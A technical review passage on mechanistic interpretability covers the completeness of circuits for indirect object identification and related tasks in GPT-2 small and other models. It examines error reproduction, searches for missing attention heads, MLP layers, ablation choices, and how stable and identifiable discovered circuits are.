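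Methods that learn which components to keep can produce circuits that differ more from the hand-found list. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained a mask that replaces as many heads, MLP layers and neurons as possible with their values from a corrupted prompt. Their IOI circuit keeps 34 heads, but none in layers 1, 6, 8 or 11. It leaves out at least six of the 26 hand-found heads, including two S-Inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, so at least 14 of the heads it keeps are not on the list.

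This doesn't prove that the hand search missed 14 heads, because the training rewards the circuit for scoring the right name higher as well as for matching the model. The resulting circuit may do the task well without doing it the way the model does. That could also explain why the circuit lacks Negative Name Mover 11.10.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that lacks something the model uses should sometimes answer differently from the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that developed the spectral method) looked for such differences on prompts the model gets wrong. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The hand-found circuit ranks "Sara" higher, which is correct but differs from the model.

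Ordinary measures hardly register such cases because they are rare. Out of 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing a single mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and those that it gets wrong:

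| Circuit | Right answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Right answers, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's right answers but only about 15% of its errors. EAP-IG does best on errors, but its circuit contains a fifth of all the edges in the model. Resample ablation raises the hand-found circuit's score on errors to 40.6%. Part of this increase may arise because the circuit makes more mistakes overall, since it now also chooses the wrong name on almost 9% of the prompts that the model gets right.

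On IOI, the hand-found circuit matches the model's errors much less often than its right answers. Close calls, where a small difference in logits changes the answer, explain little of this gap. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer for which the model's two logits were about equally far apart, and the circuit still matched 94.9% of these right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. Close calls explain more of the gap on some multiple-choice science questions.

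The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits miss them either. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them, up from 9.3%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B got 38% of the examples used for the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

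The hand-found docstring circuit has the same weakness to a lesser degree. With mean ablation, it matches 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges matches fewer right answers (65.6%) but more errors (69.4%), so a circuit can reproduce errors about as well as it reproduces right answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test greater-than because GPT-2 small's top answer on that task is always correct, which leaves no errors to reproduce.

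### Searching for the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads missing from the IOI circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position, such as the last word, the position of "Mary", or a fixed number of words before the end. Excluding the 26 head-position pairs already in the circuit left 3,574 candidates.

Testing every candidate at every step would have taken too long, so they used gradients to choose which ones to test. They gave each candidate a gate *g*, which is 0 when the head is ablated at that position and 1 when it is restored:

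output = *μ* + *g*(*o* − *μ*).

Here *o* is the head's normal output in the circuit and *μ* is its average over prompts with three different names. The researchers also defined a loss *L* that is high when the circuit disagrees with the model's choice of name. The score of a candidate is how quickly opening its gate would lower the loss:

score = −∂*L*/∂*g* = −(*o* − *μ*) · ∂*L*/∂*output*.

This is the attribution patching formula applied to the circuit instead of the full model. In the full model, two interchangeable heads can each seem unimportant because either can compensate for the loss of the other. Here, all the heads outside the circuit start ablated, so neither can compensate for the other. However, two missing heads that work only together can both score zero.

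The search used 42,584 training prompts, including 463 errors, and repeated these steps:

1. Score every unused candidate with the gradient.
2. Take the four highest-scoring candidates and form test groups: each one alone, each pair, and all four. Also form groups from the top 8 and the top 16.
3. Actually restore the heads in each group and run the circuit on all the training prompts.
4. Keep the group with the best balance between reproducing more errors, matching the right answers and adding few heads. The penalty for lost right answers begins once agreement has fallen by more than half a percentage point.
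5. Check whether any earlier additions have become unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used gradients only to find candidates, and used exact interventions to decide which ones to add. They then used a separate set of prompts to choose a small extension and remove additions that made little difference. This left 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, compared with 26 in the original circuit.

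They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The hand-found circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%) and the extended one 169 (75.1%). On the prompts the model got right, agreement with the model fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, a net gain of only 31 prompts, which would barely change a measure averaged over all 26,000.

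Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. In the first, adding random heads with a similar arrangement of positions also increased the share of errors reproduced, but only to a median of 29.3% and a maximum of 41.3%. About a quarter of the improvement could therefore come from adding that many heads of any kind. In the second, Zhang and colleagues left the hand-found circuit unchanged but shifted its logits towards the repeated name by a constant, chosen so that the circuit would match about as many right answers as the extended one did. The shifted circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, which suggests that the added heads carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

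The improvement also held under resample ablation, although the search had used mean ablation. Agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on right answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. It is less certain how much agreement on right answers the extended circuit loses under mean ablation. In another check on 5,200 new prompts, it lost 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

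Zhang and colleagues name only five of the added heads: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10. The search added all five at the position of the correct name, "Mary" in the usual example. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 were already in the hand-found circuit as Duplicate Token heads, but only at the second "John". The hand-found circuit therefore lacked some heads entirely and omitted others at positions where they also affect the answer.

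### How the added heads change the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 newly reproduced errors by patching values between the two circuits. They found two ways the added heads lead to the wrong name.

The first involves the object in the sentence, such as the bone that Courtney gives. Some of the added heads carry information from the object's position, which changes what the S-Inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The Name Movers then attend to "Courtney" more and copy it.

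To test whether this signal is enough to cause the errors, the researchers measured how the circuits differed in the part of the S-Inhibition heads' output that comes from the second "Courtney". They added only this difference to the queries of the hand-found circuit's Name Movers, including the negative and backup ones. The circuit then predicted the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. This change alone can therefore make the original Name Movers produce most of the errors.

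A second experiment tested whether the object matters. The researchers copied each prompt and replaced the object with "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They then ran the extended circuit on the original prompt, but gave the added heads the object information from the copy and left their attention weights unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the experiment with the S-Inhibition heads' outputs held at their earlier values, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts partly through the S-Inhibition heads and partly by other routes.

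The original circuit had no components to handle this kind of influence. But the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters, because "snack" differs from the original words in many ways.

The second mechanism involves the five first-layer heads. Their outputs at the position of the right name pass through later MLP layers and change the keys that the Name Movers use to find it. In one example, the ordinary Name Movers retrieve the right name, "Katie", less strongly, and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more strongly, which lowers the logit for "Katie". Both changes favour the wrong name, "Vanessa".

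When Zhang and colleagues patched the Name Movers' keys at the right name's position, the hand-found circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Patching the keys at either occurrence of the wrong name, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, the two mechanisms overlap on at least 18 prompts, where either change alone produces the error.

These results are better evidence of missing components than a high gradient score, because each count comes from an intervention. However, the interventions were made in the two circuits, with many of the model's other heads ablated. A change that causes an error in the hand-found circuit may have a smaller effect in the full model. The extended circuit also fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a circuit to be correct.

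### MLP layers

The search for missing heads left all 12 MLP layers switched on, as Wang and colleagues had done, so it cannot show which of them the circuit needs, even though the changes to the Name Movers' keys pass through these layers.

The causal evidence for a role in IOI is strongest for the first MLP layer, because ablating it reverses the average logit difference. But Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that EAP underestimated the layer's input from the token embeddings.

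Scores for MLP layers are generally less reliable than scores for heads. Arora and colleagues found that, across the tasks in the MIB benchmark, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their learned ranking about MLP layers but not about heads. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the methods generally agreed, except for the MLP scores from ordinary attribution patching.

The difference is large enough to make a circuit fail. The table shows the circuit performance ratio (CPR) on IOI for methods that rank heads and MLP layers together. A score of about 0.25 means the circuit fails almost completely.

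| Ranking of whole components in GPT-2 small | CPR |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.54 |
| Noising each component separately | 1.55 |
| Denoising each component separately | 0.33 |
| Learned ranking | 1.83 |

Ten-step integrated gradients did as well as noising each component separately, so averaging the gradients seems to fix most of the problem. But these figures measure how well the circuits perform the task, and a ranking can score highly even if it misses some MLP layers that the model uses.

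Haider and colleagues' method could remove MLP layers as well as heads. They applied it to IOI, greater-than and a task in which the model predicts "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Heads kept | MLP layers kept | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 95.8% |
| Greater-than | 9 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 99.2% |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 of 144 | 3 of 12 | 98.4% |

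The IOI circuit keeps substantial parts of the MLPs in layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, where it has no attention heads. Haider and colleagues' table lists six MLP layers for both the IOI and greater-than circuits, although they conclude that most MLP layers are essential for IOI but not for greater-than. The IOI circuit keeps more of each layer on average, with about 53% of the hidden neurons compared with about 18% for the greater-than circuit.

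Accuracy on IOI shows that the retained heads and MLP layers are together sufficient for most prompts, but not that each retained layer is necessary. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any one of the later MLP layers, including the retained layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, had little effect. The presence of these four layers in the pruned circuit is therefore not strong evidence that any one of them has a specific role.

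The layers that Haider and colleagues removed may also be relevant. Their method replaces a removed component's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, one from the same task with a different right answer. An MLP layer that does the same thing on both prompts would therefore count as unnecessary even if the model relies on it.

EAP and Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLP layers on every task in this comparison, but this is weak evidence of their importance. Haider and colleagues counted a layer as kept unless it had lost all its incoming or outgoing connections, so a few weak edges could be enough to keep it. The EAP circuit for IOI also had 0% accuracy, so it is not useful evidence about how the model does the task.

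MLP layers are important for IOI in Llama models as well as in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B, Haider and colleagues could remove 91% of the attention heads but only 28% of the MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the remaining late heads had roles similar to the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads, while the early layers contributed mainly through their MLPs.

For greater-than, the pruned circuit partly supports the hand-found one. It relies on a large first MLP layer, uses nothing in layers 2 to 5, and then uses components in layers 8 to 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already shown by path patching that MLP layers 8 to 11 have large direct effects on the answer, so a separate method provides causal evidence for these layers. The hand-found circuit also includes MLP layers 2 and 3, which the pruned circuit omits. Haider and colleagues showed that a circuit can do the task when both of these layers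 receive corrupted values, but the intact model may still use them.

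## Whether a task has one complete circuit

The 26-head circuit can be called complete only if GPT-2 small has a definite set of components for indirect object identification (IOI). But the components a search finds depend on the ablation, the prompts, the data sample and the settings of the search method. Some of this variation may be noise, but some may mean that there is no single correct set.

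### How the ablation changes the task

Miller and colleagues (2024) retested published circuits under different ablations. Wang and colleagues had ablated the heads outside the IOI circuit, which left intact some connections that aren't part of the circuit, such as those from the Previous Token heads straight to the Name Movers. With this method, the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the published graph, the figure rose to nearly 150%, so the circuit's logit gap between the right and wrong names was much larger than the full model's.

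Even the 87% depends on how it is calculated. Miller and colleagues could reproduce it only by averaging the replacement values over about four prompts, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. They suspect that an average over so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. The figure is also a ratio of two averages, which hides large differences between prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 1,000% on the second. On some real prompts, Miller and colleagues found values above 10,000%.

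The docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Its reported accuracy of 58%, against 56% for the full model, came from resampling the outputs of whole heads. Miller and colleagues got a very different result when they ablated connections instead, and the score dropped sharply when they kept each part of the circuit only at its specified token positions. When they ablated connections, switching from resample to mean ablation raised the score again. A third circuit, which Pythia-2.8B uses to recall an athlete's sport, fell to zero accuracy under resample ablation. Resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong sport, while mean ablation leaves it guessing among three.

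Some of these disagreements have a clear solution. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections at certain positions, they should test exactly those connections at those positions. The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation is harder, because each changes what the circuit has to compute. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Mean ablation over similar prompts supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so the prompts alone do not determine which circuit is correct.

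Miller and colleagues studied two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program. Conmy and colleagues had defined the true circuits in these models by zero ablation but searched for them with resample ablation, and three search methods seemed to do fairly badly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits by resample ablation and made all three methods ablate connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. In these models, each type of ablation had a definite correct circuit, but the circuits differed.

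### Changing the prompts

According to the usual account of the IOI circuit, the model finds the repeated name and rules it out. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this method should fail because both names repeat. In one version, a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives the drink. A longer version mentions Mary a third time. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

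| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model does worse when the prompt repeats the correct name, as Wang and colleagues had found, but the circuit's performance hardly drops. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. On the original prompts, only the second "John" had an important route into the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, so the published circuit includes no route from the other names. Running the circuit ablates those other routes, so the heads can detect only the repetition of "John". In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the circuit it attends mainly to "John". The circuit therefore gets the right answer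 because the ablation removes the information that makes the full model do worse.

When the researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the original components again, and the only new connections came from the extra input tokens. The new circuits shared 92% of their edges with the original when the right name appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times. The original circuit therefore includes the heads needed for these prompts but lacks some of the edges. The same heads also may not do the same thing on every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt and found that they fall into families associated with different templates. The same Name Mover could keep its general role while carrying different internal signals.

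### Different circuits that do the same thing

Those experiments changed the wording along with the names. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three datasets for each. They ran ACDC on every dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and obtained 75 circuits.

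The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different token-frequency bands had an average index of 0.366, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 54% of their edges. Circuits from the same band had an average index of only 0.385, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new data of the same kind, and token frequency added little.

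The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on one another's datasets. A circuit from one dataset was between 99.0% and 101.7% as accurate on another dataset from the same band. When the researchers added edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five, accuracy in the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as in the condition the added edges came from. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

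To check that these tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

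This is good evidence that circuits can look different while implementing the same mechanism, but it doesn't show that any of them is complete, since each left out edges that another search had used. Removing a circuit almost always reduced accuracy to zero. But this also removed the core that the alternatives share, so it couldn't show how many ways the rest of the circuit can be built. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can work equally well. They leave open whether the model also contains fully independent pathways.

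Their search made one decision about each edge for all token positions, so it could not tell whether two bands used the same edge in different places. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that adding up an edge's scores across positions can also distort the ranking of edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though the first edge has the higher peak score.

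On IOI in GPT-2 small, letting an edge's scores at different positions cancel out changed about 17% of the top 1% of edges, while changing the data changed 4%. Haklay and colleagues therefore score each edge separately at each position. For prompts of different lengths, they first group tokens by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. On the greater-than task, their circuits were as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. A circuit that ignores position can therefore be too large and still lack an important edge.

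### Samples and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the source of the instability. They measured each edge's effect in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so the effect itself varies. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A circuit search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can produce a different circuit.

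They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, using IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. The table gives averages over models and tasks, but the paraphrases did not cover agreement.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index between circuits | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
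| Generating new prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats some of the others, so part of the instability in the first row may come from having too few distinct prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

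Changing the settings had a larger effect. The paper compared seven versions of the EAP family on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and one circuit had an index of only 0.071 with the most typical one. However, these circuits were tiny, with listed sizes of 3 to 12, and they disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about whether a task has several good circuits. The paper also separates instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from the deeper problem of several circuits fitting equally well. Interchangeable edges, as in an OR gate, can cause both problems.

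One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search 1,000 times, each time deleting every prompt with probability *p*. They include an edge if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the runs and exclude it if it is absent from more than *τ*. Otherwise the method abstains, and the edge stays out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude an edge then stay the same after any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

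*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋.

With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the guarantee covers a single change. Covering 59 changes at the same *τ* requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, so the original dataset must be large.

In GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30.0%. For the greater-than task, the figures were 1.0% and 4.0%. But a stable circuit can still be incomplete. If two edges are interchangeable and the search picks each in half the runs, the method abstains on both, even though the model may need one of them. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

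### Several perfect circuits in one network

No amount of data would single out one circuit if several fit the behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them reproduced the full network's answers without error. On average, each circuit also allowed 535.8 consistent accounts of which logical operations its neurons perform.

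Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations, each a circuit with one interpretation, from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These 85 circuits were tested only for faithfulness, and an incomplete circuit can pass that test. They therefore show that faithfulness isn't enough to identify a single circuit, which is weaker than showing that no complete circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently from such small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

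### Is "the complete circuit" undefined?

The best argument that a task's complete circuit is undefined starts from Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness, which requires the circuit's score *F* to stay close to the model's when both lose the same components. *F* has no value until someone chooses the prompts, the ablation and how to divide the model into components. Different choices can give different complete circuits, and nothing in the model makes one choice correct. Even after these choices, someone must set a threshold for "close", and several circuits may meet it.

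The question can be partly answered by calling a component relevant if removing it ever changes the score, whether the model is intact or other components have already been removed. Once the researcher fixes the prompts, the ablation and the components, exactly one set contains all the relevant components and no others. This set passes the completeness test with no error, because removing irrelevant components never changes the score. The complete circuit is therefore well defined, but it depends on the researcher's choices.

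Another reply is that the mechanism matters more than the exact subgraph. In the copying task, the edges common to all conditions disproportionately involved heads that attend to the previous token, which are part of the standard copying mechanism. Two researchers could therefore describe the same algorithm correctly while listing different edges. This reply defends the explanation but gives up the claim that either list is complete. Méloux and colleagues consider the similar position that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a model will do and helps people control it.

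### Completeness and size

The set of all relevant components may include almost the whole model. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so most of them probably shift the logits at least slightly. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete, but treating it as the circuit doesn't explain how it performs the task.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how quickly a circuit can grow as the required faithfulness rises. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens of web text, and trained a second copy on the same text to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges an EAP-IG circuit needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

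| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Training with harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, 3% of the edges gave 85% faithfulness, but reaching 95% faithfulness took almost half of the edges. These counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, and a more accurate ranking might need fewer edges. The second model needed only 2,000 edges for 95%, so the number of edges needed to include weaker contributors depends on the model as well as the task. These figures measure only faithfulness. Completeness is a stricter requirement and is likely to take more edges. The extended IOI circuit has more than three times as many head-position pairs as the original, and it still misses a quarter of the model's errors.

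Researchers can also trade completeness for a smaller circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a method that prunes the same graph under several settings and keeps only the edges that survive every time. The resulting circuit was 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned versions and kept 86% of the full graph's causal influence. A circuit that small is much easier to inspect, but the missing 14% may include the influence of weak or interchangeable components that a search for completeness is meant to find.
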